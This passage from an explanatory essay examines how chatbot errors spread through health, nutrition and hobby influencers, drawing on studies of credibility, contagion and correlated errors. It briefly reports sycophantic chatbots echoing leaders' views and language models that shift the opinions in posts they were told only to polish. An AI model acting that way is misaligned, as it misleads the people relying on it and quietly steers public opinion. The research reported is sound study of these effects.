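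In the second part, Maurya and colleagues put the personas in random order, using each one at most twice in a chain. This distorted the facts much more than in the first part, and 179 of the 210 chains (85%) reached the propaganda range. A persona that keeps a fact once will probably keep it again, but in a mixed chain, each new persona may have a different reason to drop it. Even if each rewriter had a 95% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact would have an 86% chance of surviving three rewrites but only a 21% chance of surviving thirty.

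Most claims in a niche community probably pass through a few people rather than thirty, so the first rewrites matter most. In the ten worst single-persona chains, many texts lost few facts over the first four rewrites, then deteriorated sharply between about the fifth and the ninth. Some reached the range for lies at the first rewrite. Because the propagation rate averages all thirty versions, it usually overstates the damage from a single influencer's rewrite.

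The index also can't show whether a rewriter catches errors, because it compares each version with the original article and treats the original as true. If the original were the chatbot's answer about the extract, an influencer who copied the wrong dose would add nothing to her misinformation index, while one who corrected it from the label would add a point. Maurya and colleagues prompted the medical expert to clarify incorrect health claims, but they did not plant any for it to find.

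### Do simulated influencers behave like real ones?

The experiment also assumes that a model playing an influencer behaves like a real one. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested a similar assumption against three surveys of 1,571 people in the United States and South Korea, who had rated false claims about public health, climate change and pandemic politics. One claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals.

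Several language models received a profile of each respondent, with details such as age, attitudes, media habits and the people the respondent discussed things with. The models then had to answer as that respondent when asked how accurate each claim was and whether the respondent would share it.

The simulated answers had roughly the right distribution and correlated modestly with the real ones, but the simulated people were too consistent. Among real respondents, the correlation between believing a claim and being willing to share it was 0.61 for public health, 0.42 for climate change and 0.34 for pandemic politics. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together.) The correlation was stronger among the simulated people. The models also relied heavily on attitudes and habits and largely ignored personal networks, which the real data did not justify. The profiles explained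 only 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but much more in the simulated ones.

This is a problem for the simulated lifestyle influencer, because its prompt contains almost nothing except attitudes and goals. It leaves out details such as a friend who is a dietitian or a follower who complained about last week's video. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the contrast between careless influencers and careful experts. Choi and colleagues tested survey answers, not rewriting, so their results don't show how large the exaggeration is. Still, the finding that repeated rewriting loses facts seems more reliable than the ranking of which personas lose the most.

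### What nutrition influencers publish

Real posts are better evidence of how well influencers filter claims. Shine and Minehan (2026), in *Nutrition in the Influencer Era*, collected 37,364 nutrition posts that 100 popular influencers shared on Instagram and TikTok between March 2024 and March 2025. In a random sample of 1,000 of these posts, they classified 785 as misinformation.

*With a pinch of salt* (Harmse, 2026) reports that the sample contained ten posts from each influencer, all of whom had more than 100,000 followers. Shine and Minehan scored each post on whether it matched the evidence and whether it supported a balanced understanding of food without needless fear, moralising or restriction. They rated 168 posts as high quality and the remaining 47 as neutral.

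That definition of misinformation is broad. A video that correctly says a snack is high in sugar but then calls parents who buy it irresponsible would presumably lose marks for the second part. The share of posts with a false factual statement is therefore probably below 78.5%.

An earlier Australian study shows how much the definition matters. Deakin University's *Bad influence* (2024) describes an audit of nearly 700 Instagram posts by influencers and brands that also had more than 100,000 followers. The researchers found inaccurate nutrition information in 45% of the posts. When they also considered qualifications, evidence, advertising and commercial interests, they rated nine out of ten as low quality.

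Sampling error is a smaller worry. If the 1,000 posts in the newer study were independent, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Posts by the same influencer tend to be similar, but even if all ten from each influencer were alike, the margin would be about 8 points and the low end of the range would still be above 70%. The estimate describes a typical popular influencer's output. The share of misinformation among the posts people see could be higher or lower, depending on which posts are most popular.

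Shine and Minehan did not measure AI use, so their results don't show how many of the 785 posts began with a chatbot. Many of these influencers probably held the same views before chatbots existed. The study does show that they screen claims poorly before posting. Someone who regularly publishes unsupported claims about food is unlikely to hold back a similar claim just because a chatbot wrote it.

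Some of these influencers might even post less misinformation if they read out a chatbot's answers unchanged. The audit of 2025 chatbots that BMJ Group publicised rated about half of their answers problematic, and newer models are better. The two teams used different standards, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a false post about nutrition may well have started as a chatbot's correct answer.

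### Adding personal authority

When the influencer tells her followers about the extract, she gives the dose as her own advice, which can help to catch an error. If she takes the extract herself, she knows roughly how many capsules she swallows each morning, and she may think 1,500 milligrams is too much. A trained dietitian might notice the confusion between herb and extract without looking at the bottle.

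Only 24 of the 100 popular nutrition influencers in Shine and Minehan's study had verifiable nutrition qualifications. *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) lists some of the titles that others used, such as "holistic nutritionist", "cancer coach" and "clean eating expert". Many cited certificates from commercial or unaccredited programmes. These titles can make a claim more convincing without making the influencer any better at checking it.

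A smaller group of accounts shows a similar pattern. Faunalytics' *How Instagram Influencers Spread Nutrition Misinformation* summarises *Nutrition Misinformation in the Digital Age*, a report by Rooted Research Collective and Freedom Food Alliance on 53 "super-spreaders". Nearly 60% had no formal qualifications in health or nutrition, though many still called themselves doctors based on alternative or unrelated degrees. Only 13% were verified medical doctors. The report focused on accounts known for misinformation, so they aren't typical of influencers. Faunalytics supports animal advocacy, which gives it a stake in debates about diet.

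Influencers often leave out the source of a claim too. Harrison Dupré reports that creators called ingredients "toxic" without citing credible research. When they did cite something, it was often an old study, research that hadn't been peer-reviewed, or an activist group's opinion piece. The chatbot's link to a review article would have been a better source than these, but the influencer left it out.

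### Commercial motives

Of the 100 influencers in the nutrition study, 76 promoted supplements, 71 promoted food products, 63 marketed their own books and 46 sold advice, according to Harrison Dupré. Nearly 20% ran Amazon storefronts for health products. Financial interests were also common in the other samples. The University of Sydney reports that 68% of the account holders who posted about medical tests had them, and Faunalytics reports the same of 96% of the super-spreaders, some of whom reportedly earned over $100,000 a month.

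These percentages don't show that selling made the posts worse. Almost all of the nutrition influencers sold something, so there were few non-sellers to compare them with. An influencer may also sell a supplement because she already believes in it.

Money could still affect which model errors she catches. An influencer who sells the herbal extract will probably check an answer that says it doesn't work more carefully than one that praises it. Suppose a chatbot gives her ten wrong answers that would hurt sales and ten that would help them. If she catches eight of the first ten and two of the second, she posts ten errors, and eight of them favour her product even though the chatbot's errors were evenly split. This is an inference about how people check claims, and none of these studies tested it.

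A commercial partner can also catch errors. The manufacturer of the extract knows the dose on its label and could be liable if a customer got hurt. If it reviewed the script before paying for the video, it would have a good chance of spotting the 1,500 milligrams, but it would have less reason to restore the sentence about small trials.

An influencer who notices an error might still post it. Choi and colleagues cite research in which people shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate, and note that people often share things to entertain others or express an identity. Influencers also have a financial motive. Training influencers to check claims would do little to stop them from posting claims they already know are false.

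Followers may never learn that a post is selling something or that a chatbot wrote it. Harrison Dupré reports that most of the products in the nutrition posts were promoted without an advertising disclosure, even though the posts had features that would require one under rules such as those of the US Federal Trade Commission. A creator who doesn't disclose a payment when she is supposed to has little reason to volunteer that a chatbot wrote her script.

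## Why followers believe influencers

The nutrition influencer's followers see a woman they like, who tells them that a herbal extract balanced her blood sugar. The review article behind the claim isn't in the video, and few of them could assess it anyway. They can assess her, so they judge the claim by whether they believe her.

Source credibility is researchers' term for how believable a person seems to an audience. *Assessing the Credibility and Authenticity of Social Media Content* (Jenkins, Ilicic and colleagues, 2020) divides it into expertise, or whether the person seems to know the subject, and trustworthiness, or whether they seem honest about it. Both are impressions, so an influencer can seem knowledgeable or honest without being so.

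The research on these impressions covers how claims pass from influencers to followers. Hardly any of it used claims that came from a chatbot, but followers who don't know where a claim came from have no reason to treat a chatbot's claim differently.

### Seeming real and seeming familiar

In *Young Adults' Use of Different Social Media Platforms for Health Information*, young adults said they mostly relied on instinct to judge what they saw. They looked at the person and the quality of the presentation more than at the content. They wanted someone who seemed "real", and they took personal stories as a sign of that. By this standard, the influencer improved the chatbot's answer when she cut the mention of small trials and mentioned her own blood sugar.

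Familiarity also makes influencers more believable. A follower who has watched an influencer cook breakfast for two years knows her kitchen and her children's names, but the influencer doesn't know the follower exists. This one-sided familiarity with a public figure is called a parasocial relationship. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which such relationships could influence health attitudes and behaviour, though the size of the effect varied by context.

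The best test of whether creators change minds over months comes from politics. Before the 2024 election, Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five left-leaning creators (*How social media creators shape mass politics*, 2025). To make sure people watched, they offered part of the sample $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' non-political content. People in the quiz groups watched about 11 to 15 videos per creator between August and December.

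Their policy views moved left by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with people who followed creators with no political content. That is a small shift, roughly from the 50th to the 54th percentile, but it is larger than campaign advertising usually produces. People who felt most connected to their creators moved the most. Participants hadn't chosen these creators themselves, so real fans might move further.

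Some of the creators posted only occasionally about policy. Participants rated them as more informative and trustworthy than the openly political creators, and each of their political videos probably had a larger effect. Similarly, the trust that the shrimp moderator earned on another subject helps her when she gives advice on medicines. But the creators weren't spreading errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an attached follower would notice one.

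### The same advice from different sources

To isolate the effect of the source, Li and Shi (2025), in *Who do we follow online?*, kept each message the same and changed only who it was said to come from. The 810 participants each read one of four short posts about weight management and imagined that it came from a parent, a friend, a colleague, a doctor, a health influencer, a news agency, Wikipedia or an AI chatbot. One post recommended eating only within an eight-hour window each day, another advised against it, and the other two were about the best time to exercise. Participants then said whether they would take the advice.

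The share of people who intended to comply with a post was 13 to 17 percentage points higher when it came from an identifiable person or organisation than when the same post came from Wikipedia or a chatbot. The share was another 11 to 16 points higher when the identifiable source was a parent, friend or colleague rather than a doctor, influencer or news agency.

Credibility explained only about a fifth of the advantage of identifiable sources. Advice from friends and family provoked less reactance, the irritation people feel when they think someone is trying to manipulate them, and this explained over two-fifths of their advantage.

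These results suggest that a wrong dose from a chatbot becomes more persuasive when an influencer presents it as her own advice. The size of the increase is uncertain because Li and Shi combined influencers with doctors and news agencies in their main comparisons. A separate estimate for influencers would have been rough anyway, with only about 100 people per source. Participants also imagined an unnamed influencer. Someone they had followed for years might have affected them more like a friend would, and provoked less reactance.

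Both gaps were larger among people with chronic illnesses. Li and Shi had no hypothesis about this in advance, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, it would matter for communities that form around a health condition.

Other experiments have used false claims. *A dangerous bond?* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 549 young social media users in Germany. An influencer's misinformation about mental health made participants' beliefs less accurate, whether or not they identified strongly with the influencer. The University of Vienna's *Health misinformation by social media influencers* summarises a similar experiment with 562 Americans aged 18 to 25. False claims in TikTok videos again made participants' beliefs less accurate, but also lowered their trust in the influencer and weakened the parasocial relationship.

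Some viewers seem to have believed a false claim while thinking less of the person who made it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people believe a claim because they trust the speaker. Perhaps viewers who know nothing about a subject accept plausible statements more or less by default. Attachment to an influencer would then matter mostly because it keeps people watching, which exposes them to more errors.

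The American experiment found that overgeneralised messages, in which an influencer presents a true personal story as advice for everyone, also made beliefs less accurate. Even if the nutrition influencer's blood sugar really improved, her video would still mislead people whose bodies or medicines differ from hers.

### What Pew found about health influencers

The largest description of these influencers and their audience comes from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Moms, Coaches, Doctors, Entrepreneurs* (Stocking, Widjaya and colleagues, 2026) examined the profiles of 6,828 people who regularly post about health and wellness for Americans and have more than 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. It recorded how each person described their own background.

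| Background given in the profile | Share of influencers |
|---|---|
| Any health profession | 41% |
| Conventional medicine, such as doctors and nurses | 17% |
| Allied health, such as physical therapists and pharmacists | 7% |
| Complementary or alternative health, such as naturopaths and chiropractors | 7% |
| Dietitian or nutritionist | 6% |
| Mental health | 4% |
| Coach | 31% |
| Entrepreneur | 28% |
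| Life experience, such as an illness or weight loss | 13% |
| No background given | 16% |

(An influencer can appear in several rows, and the five rows below "Any health profession" are types of it.)

Followers who look for expertise will often find influencers who claim it, but influencers write these descriptions themselves. Most of the nutrition influencers in Shine and Minehan's study had no verifiable qualifications in the subject. A genuine title may also be in another field. For example, a plastic surgeon's medical degree is weak evidence that she knows about herbal extracts.

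Pew also surveyed just over 5,000 US adults in June 2025 and a similar number that October. About 40% said they had gotten health and wellness information from influencers or podcasts, including half of those under 50. Among this audience, 67% mostly came across the information by chance, while 33% mostly went looking for it.

Parasocial relationships therefore explain less than they first seem to. Someone who comes across a video by chance may never have seen the influencer before, and can judge them only by a few seconds of manner and appearance, plus their profile if the viewer opens it. But a chance encounter can also be a post from a familiar account that happens to mention health, so the 67% figure doesn't measure how many viewers are new to the influencer.

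Only 18% of the audience said that what they heard was extremely or very different from what their health care providers told them, and 38% saw little or no difference. A wrong dose won't stand out if most of an influencer's advice sounds like the doctor's.

### Acting on advice without fully trusting it

Followers say they are sceptical. In Pew's June survey, 10% of people who use health influencers or podcasts trusted all or most of the information, 65% trusted some of it, and 24% trusted little or none. These users make up 40% of US adults, so only about 4% of all US adults have that much trust in influencers. Drug Topics' *Social Media Shapes Health Decisions Despite Widespread Distrust* (2026) cites a poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 61% of people who follow health influencers thought the influencers were motivated mainly by money.

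This could limit how far errors spread, but the trust figures cover influencers in general. A follower who believes everything one influencer tells her and ignores nine others could truthfully say she trusts some of the information, and she would still believe that one influencer's errors. In the same audience, 54% said influencers had helped them understand how to be healthy, and 12% said influencers had made them more confused.

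People can also act on a claim they only half believe. Suppose a follower thinks there is a 30% chance that the extract works. A bottle costs $20, and better blood sugar would be worth $100 to her. The expected benefit is 0.3 × $100 = $30, which is more than the price, so buying makes sense to her, as it would at any probability above 20%. The influencer lowered the amount of trust the follower needed by cutting the warning about diabetes medicine. If the video had included it, she might have counted that risk as another $50 of cost, and would then have needed to be 70% sure.

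Some social media users surely act on health information they distrust, but the totals from a 2024 national survey don't show how many. HealthDay's *Most US adults report health related engagement with social media* describes an analysis of the survey, which had 7,278 respondents. Of the social media users, 21.6% said they had made health decisions based on what they saw there. Drug Topics reports that 77.7% of users in the survey thought the health information they saw was false or misleading, and calls the combination a "profound paradox". But the two figures add up to 99.3%, so in principle everyone who acted could have come from the minority who weren't suspicious.

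People don't reliably check information they distrust. KFF found that among people who get health information from social media, only 36% usually check it with a doctor, 35% with another online source, and 21% on a health agency's website.

Studies that go beyond opinions give mixed results. In the German experiment, the false claims changed beliefs but had no consistent effect on what people intended to do. Chmel and colleagues measured actual behaviour and found that following either type of creator with some political content raised donations to liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points, but didn't make people more likely to vote or protest. Perhaps influencers can prompt small, easy actions, such as buying a supplement, more readily than demanding ones. The health studies relied on intentions or on people's own reports, so the researchers didn't observe anyone following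 bad advice.

### Errors that practice exposes

A follower who acts on a false claim may find out that it is false. Whether she does depends a lot on the subject.

Suppose a crochet influencer posts a chatbot's pattern for a toy rabbit. One round starts with 12 stitches and adds one in every second stitch, which makes 18, but the pattern gives the total as 24. Anyone who counts will notice within minutes and lose only a little yarn. A beginner may assume she miscounted and start again, but after the third attempt she will probably suspect the pattern.

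A follower who takes a herbal extract for her blood sugar can't tell whether it works. Blood sugar rises and falls for many reasons, and because she takes a capsule every morning, she can't compare her readings with and without it. If her readings improve, she credits the extract.

Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, created this situation in an experiment. Psychology students played doctors, saw 50 imaginary patients one at a time, and decided whether to give each an untested medicine. The medicine did nothing, and 70% of the patients recovered with or without it. Blanco and colleagues told 39 students that the medicine always caused a permanent rash and mentioned no side effects to the other 35.

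The students who knew of no side effects gave the medicine more often, by about 34 percentage points, and rated it about 22 points more effective on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference in use statistically accounted for the whole difference in ratings. A student who treats 40 of the 50 patients will see about 28 recoveries with the medicine and 7 without it. The recovery rate is 70% either way (28 out of 40 and 7 out of 10), but the 28 apparent successes are easier to notice than the equal rates.

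A harmless but useless supplement fits this pattern well, because people have little reason to stop taking it. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* gives the example of echinacea, a herbal cold remedy that regular users may keep believing in despite their own experience, because colds clear up anyway. *Reducing the causal illusion* lists supplements against dementia among treatments without scientific support. A user who gets worse while taking them can always suppose that she would have declined faster without them.

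The students had no influencer telling them what to expect, and their patients weren't real. A follower who bought a bottle on the advice of someone she trusts might be even quicker to see what she hopes to see, or she might watch her own body more carefully than a student watches a cartoon patient.

In these communities, trying out advice can correct the group's mistakes, but sometimes only after the first person to try it has been harmed. A shrimp keeper who adds a copper medicine in the evening and finds dead shrimp in the morning has a good idea of the cause, but that helps the next keeper more than it helps her. The same is true of a forager who eats a misidentified mushroom.

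### Corrections from experienced members

The next keeper benefits only if someone points out the error and she sees the correction. When an error shows up in practice, members can post a photo of the result, such as a lopsided rabbit or a dead colony. Correcting an error about a supplement takes a member who knows the research or reads the label closely. She will be arguing against satisfied users, because people who felt no benefit may have stopped buying it without posting.

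Contradicting a respected person is also socially difficult. The Conversation notes that advice from a fellow patient can seem more credible because the speaker understands the illness, and that rejecting it may feel like rejecting the community. It is unclear how often experienced members correct leaders anyway, but this probably varies a great deal between a forum of equals and an influencer's comment section.

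There is better evidence that corrections work once people see them. The Institute for Public Relations' *Should experts or laypeople debunk misinformation on TikTok* summarises an experiment from August 2022, in which 873 people watched TikTok videos claiming that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, then watched a correction. The corrections largely worked, whether they came from medical professionals or ordinary users. This is encouraging for hobby forums, where the person who spots a mistake usually has no formal credentials. But the researchers showed everyone the correction right after the false video, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

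A correction on a forum is easiest to find when it is the first reply. In a long thread it may be on the fourth page, and a newcomer who arrives later from a search engine may read only the moderator's post. A correction under a video is among hundreds of other comments, and the influencer can usually delete it. Viewers who come across the video by chance may not open the comments.

Timing also matters, because the forum members who treated their tanks on the evening of the moderator's post did so before anyone had shrimp deaths to report.

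## How far opinion leaders increase the spread of a claim

A few keepers would probably still have tried the copper medicine if an ordinary member of the shrimp forum had recommended it. The moderator made a difference only to the extent that more people saw or believed the claim because it came from her. Researchers have argued for decades about how large that difference usually is. Their evidence covers spread from leaders to followers and among followers, but most of it comes from studies of new drugs, new technologies and simulated people rather than false claims.

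### The dispute over tetracycline

Coleman, Katz and Menzel found that Midwestern doctors who discussed cases with one another tended to start prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline at about the same time. They took this as evidence of social contagion, in which people adopt something new because others around them have. They argued that a doctor facing an uncertain choice looks to colleagues to help interpret it.

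In *Social Contagion and Innovation*, Burt (1987) concludes that contagion was not the main reason doctors adopted the drug. The contagion he did find in the same data spread between doctors who had similar relationships with the same colleagues, whether or not they talked to each other. Such doctors are natural rivals, and one may adopt a drug to avoid looking out of date beside the other.

*Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) attributed the spread of tetracycline to marketing instead. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had the budget for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in its first year, or about two a week. "We swamped them," one sales representative said. Doctors also had little reason to consult a colleague, because tetracycline closely resembled two antibiotics already on the market, had fewer side effects, and worked quickly enough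 for a doctor to see the result in each patient.

Lederle's advertising built up over the same months that more doctors were adopting the drug. A doctor who started late had seen more advertisements and had more colleagues who prescribed it, so either could explain the decision. Van den Bulte and Lilien repeat a comparison from the sociologist Max Weber. When it starts to rain, people on a street open their umbrellas at the same time because they are reacting to the rain, not to each other.

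To separate the two explanations, they estimated each doctor's chance of writing a first prescription in a given month, using records for 121 doctors over 17 months. They measured marketing by counting pages of advertisements in three medical magazines, with a quarter of the effect wearing off each month. Before they added this measure, the odds of adopting the drug were two to three times as high for a doctor whose contacts had all adopted it as for one whose contacts hadn't. After they added it, the effect of colleagues was no longer statistically significant in any of four versions of the analysis.

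This doesn't rule out an influence from colleagues. The analysis treats hearing about the drug and deciding to use it as a single step, so, as Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge, a strong effect of advertising on the first could hide a weaker effect of colleagues on the second. The doctors' own accounts support this possibility. Sales representatives were the first source of information for 52% of them and colleagues for 10%, but colleagues were the final source for 28% and sales representatives for 5%. The findings are still disputed, since later work on the same data found a network effect and questioned the marketing effect.

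A study of a newer drug provides better evidence of contagion. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) studied 185 doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York. Doctors were more likely to adopt the drug after their contacts had, even when the analysis controlled for the sales calls each doctor received and anything else that changed from month to month. Contacts who prescribed the drug heavily had more influence. Doctors who considered themselves influential were often not the ones their colleagues named, so self-reports are a poor way to identify leaders.

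This drug treated a chronic viral infection, and doctors couldn't tell quickly whether it worked. Only 35% of them adopted it within 17 months, compared with 87% for tetracycline. Contagion seems to matter more when people can't easily judge the results for themselves. If so, a nutrition influencer probably affects followers' beliefs about a herbal extract more than a crochet influencer affects followers' beliefs about a pattern.

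### Who can start a cascade

Leaders may not start the largest cascades, even if people influence one another. Watts and Dodds tested this in simulations of 10,000 people. Each person influences a number of others chosen at random, and people who can influence many others can also be influenced by many. One person starts with a new idea, and everyone else adopts it once a large enough share of their contacts have. That share, called the threshold, averages 18% in the main example.

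Suppose everyone's threshold is 18%. Someone with five contacts adopts the idea after one of them does, because one in five is 20%. Someone with six contacts needs two of them to adopt it first, and someone with twelve needs three. Well-connected people are therefore harder to persuade, though they spread the idea further once they adopt it.

A large cascade needs many linked people who will each adopt an idea after just one of their contacts does. If people have too few contacts, the idea soon has nowhere left to spread. If they have too many, nearly everyone waits for a second or third contact to adopt, so the first adopter persuades hardly anybody. Between these extremes, almost anyone can start a cascade that covers much of the network.

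Watts and Dodds defined leaders as the 10% of people who influence the most others. When the average person influenced three people, a leader influenced about six, yet cascades that began with a leader were barely larger than those that began with an average person. This makes sense because a cascade that will reach nearly everyone anyway can't grow much larger by starting with a leader. They compare a cascade to a forest fire, whose size depends far more on wind and dry fuel than on the spark.

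Leaders mattered more in some versions of the simulation than in others.

| Condition | Effect of starting with a leader |
|---|---|
| The network can only just carry a large cascade | Clearly larger cascades, though the gain is more than proportional to the leader's contacts only in a narrow range |
| A few people influence far more others than the average person does (in one example, up to 119 compared with 3) | At best, cascades over 10 times the average size, from leaders with about 6 times as many contacts |
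| People belong to close-knit groups | Usually a smaller advantage, and sometimes smaller cascades than an average person starts |
| Each contact has a separate chance of passing on the idea, as with an infection | Slightly larger cascades, but always less than in proportion to the leader's contacts |

The version with close-knit groups looks most like the shrimp forum. Watts and Dodds think leaders do badly there because their contacts tend to be other leaders, who are hard to persuade. A real forum may not work that way. Iyengar and colleagues point out that the simulations show leaders could matter this little, but provide no evidence that real leaders do.

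The simulations also leave out bloggers with large followings. In 2007, Watts and Dodds knew of no study in which one person had directly influenced more than 100 others. Even the most influential people in their simulations reach far fewer people than an influencer with 100,000 followers.

### Claims that need repeated confirmation

Centola (2020) argues in *Influencers, Backfire Effects and the Power of the Periphery* that an opinion leader's effect depends on what is spreading. A simple contagion, such as a piece of news or a familiar idea, can spread through a single contact. In a complex contagion, people want confirmation from several others before they act, usually because the idea is risky or unfamiliar.

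Having many contacts can make a person slower to adopt an idea in a complex contagion. Suppose a chatbot convinces two shrimp keepers that they never need to change the water in their tanks. A newer member who knows ten keepers, including these two, sees 20% of her contacts doing it. The moderator knows 200, so she sees only 1% doing it. She also has more to lose if the advice turns out to be bad, because more people watch what she does. Centola argues that well-connected people often adopt such an idea only once it is already taking off, and that observers then wrongly credit them with its spread.

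He cites a study of Chinese social media that compared accounts with more than 100,000 connections to clusters of ordinary users. Content that worked as a simple contagion spread best from the large accounts. Posts from those accounts that were politically charged or dealt with social norms got little further than their direct contacts, while clusters of ordinary users could carry such content up to five times as far. *Well-connected members of tight-knit groups spread controversial ideas much more readily* (McDermott, 2021) contrasts such group members with influencers. By that description, the moderator might spread a controversial claim more effectively than a famous aquarium channel would.

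Many model errors aren't controversial, though. Centola says that influencers can easily spread misinformation that fits what a group already believes, because it works as a simple contagion. Followers can accept the claims about the copper medicine and the herbal extract without giving up a belief, because the medicine is an ordinary product with an ordinary purpose and the extract appeals to people who already like herbal remedies.

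Sycophancy probably makes this kind of error more common, because a leader's views are often her community's views too. Leaders may therefore receive mostly the kind of errors they spread well. This is an inference, since Centola doesn't discuss chatbots and his examples are mainly new technologies, social movements and attitudes to vaccines.

### A few accounts that share most false news

Counts of real posts seem to show that a few people greatly increase the spread of fake news. *Fake News on Twitter During the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched Twitter accounts to voter records and found that 0.1% of the accounts made about 80% of the fake news shares. *Supersharers of Fake News on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) found that 2,107 of roughly 664,000 registered voters on the platform, or 0.3%, shared 80% of the fake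 news in 2020. They reached 5.2% of the registered voters there.

These results are compatible with Watts and Dodds, who asked a different question. Supersharers account for so many shares partly because they repost throughout the day, which a person can do without persuading anyone. The shrimp moderator recommended the medicine only once, so she would add almost nothing to a count of shares even if every member of the forum believed her.

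Both studies also cover political news in American election years, when partisans have strong reasons to keep posting. Their figures can't be used to infer how concentrated false claims about supplements or aquarium medicines are. Those claims may be less concentrated, or they may be concentrated among sellers.

### Direct audience and resharing

A niche community is small enough that one influencer can reach most of it directly. Suppose 10,000 people keep freshwater shrimp as a serious hobby, and 6,000 of them watch the same aquarium channel. When the channel recommends the copper medicine, the claim reaches 60% of the community even if no viewer passes it on. By comparison, the most influential person in the simulations reached 119 people out of 10,000.

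Resharing adds to this. If one viewer in 500 reshares the video and each reshare reaches 100 people, each exposure causes 100/500 = 0.2 more on average, so the resharing number, R, is 0.2. The first 6,000 exposures lead to 1,200 more, those lead to 240, and so on. If D is the direct audience, the total is

D + DR + DR² + DR³ + … = D / (1 − R)

The formula works because multiplying the series by R gives the same series without its first term, D. Subtracting this new series from the original leaves only D, so the total times (1 − R) equals D. For the aquarium channel, the total is 6,000 / 0.8 = 7,500 exposures. For an ordinary member whose post reaches 40 people, the total is 50 exposures.

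| R | Total exposures from a direct audience of 40 | Total exposures from a direct audience of 6,000 | Share of exposures that come from resharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 7,500 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 12,000 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 200 | 30,000 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 60,000 | 90% |

As long as R is the same for both posts, the channel's post gets 150 times as many exposures as the member's, entirely because the channel has a larger audience. The last column equals R, which is one reason R is useful for comparing interventions. At an R of 0.2, four-fifths of the exposures come directly from the original post, so the leader's audience explains most of the claim's reach. At an R of 0.9, most people who see the claim get it from someone other than the original poster.

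The formula holds only when R is below 1. When R is 1 or higher, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the spread slows only when few new people are left to reach or people lose interest.

There is little direct evidence about R in niche communities. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption* estimates that the social multiplier of marketing among doctors in Manhattan was about 11%. If this means that contagion added 11% to marketing's direct effect, R was about 0.1, because 1 / (1 − 0.1) is about 1.11. But those doctors were adopting a drug, which takes more commitment than watching a video, and the contagion was between doctors who worked near one another.

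The total also counts exposures rather than people. If the channel's reshares reached shrimp keepers at random, about 60% of the 1,500 extra exposures would go to people who had already watched the video. That would leave at most about 600 new people, and probably fewer, because viewers tend to know other viewers. In a small community, a cascade can reach few new people if the leader already has a large direct audience.

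R is an average, so two videos with the same expected R can end up with very different totals. One reshare by the shrimp moderator may reach more keepers than fifty reshares by newcomers. People may also be more willing to reshare a leader's post than a stranger's. If the channel's R were 0.5 and the ordinary member's 0.2, the channel would get 12,000 exposures and the member 50, a 240-fold difference.

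None of this shows how many people believe the claim. A keeper who watches the video may still wait to hear the same thing from someone else before believing it.

### When several leaders repeat one model's error

A second opinion helps only if the second leader wouldn't make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose three leaders each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, such as whether a medicine is safe for shrimp. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

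If all three instead ask the same chatbot, which is also wrong 10% of the time, and repeat its answers, they will all be wrong together up to 10% of the time. That is up to 100 times as often as if they made their mistakes independently. The rate could be lower because the chatbot may answer each of them differently, or one of them may notice the mistake. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of how often real leaders err.

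A follower can't tell whether the leaders' errors are independent or the leaders have all repeated one chatbot's answer. Suppose she starts out thinking the medicine is as likely to be safe as not, and all three leaders say it is safe. If their errors are independent, this agreement is 0.9³ / 0.1³ = 729 times as likely when the medicine is safe as when it isn't, so she can be about 99.9% sure. If they have all repeated one chatbot's answer, the ratio is only 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and she should be 90% sure. She may therefore think the risk to her shrimp is about one in 700 when it is one in ten.

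The leaders could reduce this risk by checking what the chatbot told them. If each had a separate 50% chance of catching its error, all three would miss it one time in eight, and the chance that all three were wrong would fall from 10% to 1.25%. That is still more than twelve times the rate for independent errors.

Opinion leaders have never been fully independent of each other, since they read the same books and watch each other's videos. But even leaders who have never heard of each other can get the same wrong answer from one chatbot, or from different chatbots that draw on the same forum post.

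Waiting for confirmation also protects people less when leaders make the same error. A keeper who believes a claim only after hearing it from two of the five leaders she follows may hear it from three in the same week, even if none of the leaders persuaded another.

This could mislead researchers too. If the moderators of ten shrimp forums each ask a chatbot and then recommend the medicine in the same month, someone who tracks only the posts might conclude that the claim spread from the largest forum to the other nine. The chatbot would be the common cause, like Lederle's advertising in the tetracycline dispute or the rain in Weber's comparison. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the moderators asked and when, as well as what they posted.

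### AI that rewrites posts between users

A shared model can also influence a group when people write their own posts and only ask the model to improve them. LinkedIn offered a tool that did this for more than two years. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, such as gun control and abortion. Even when told to preserve the original meaning, the models changed the opinions the posts expressed, largely in the same directions as each other. One of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable towards five of six topics and less favourable towards the sixth, atheism.

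Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a social network in which an AI edits what people say to each other. An opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, everyone forms a new opinion from their own starting view and what they hear from others:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of others' opinions as the AI presents them

The number λ measures stubbornness. In the simplest version, the AI moves every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point, ν:

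opinion as presented = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × ν

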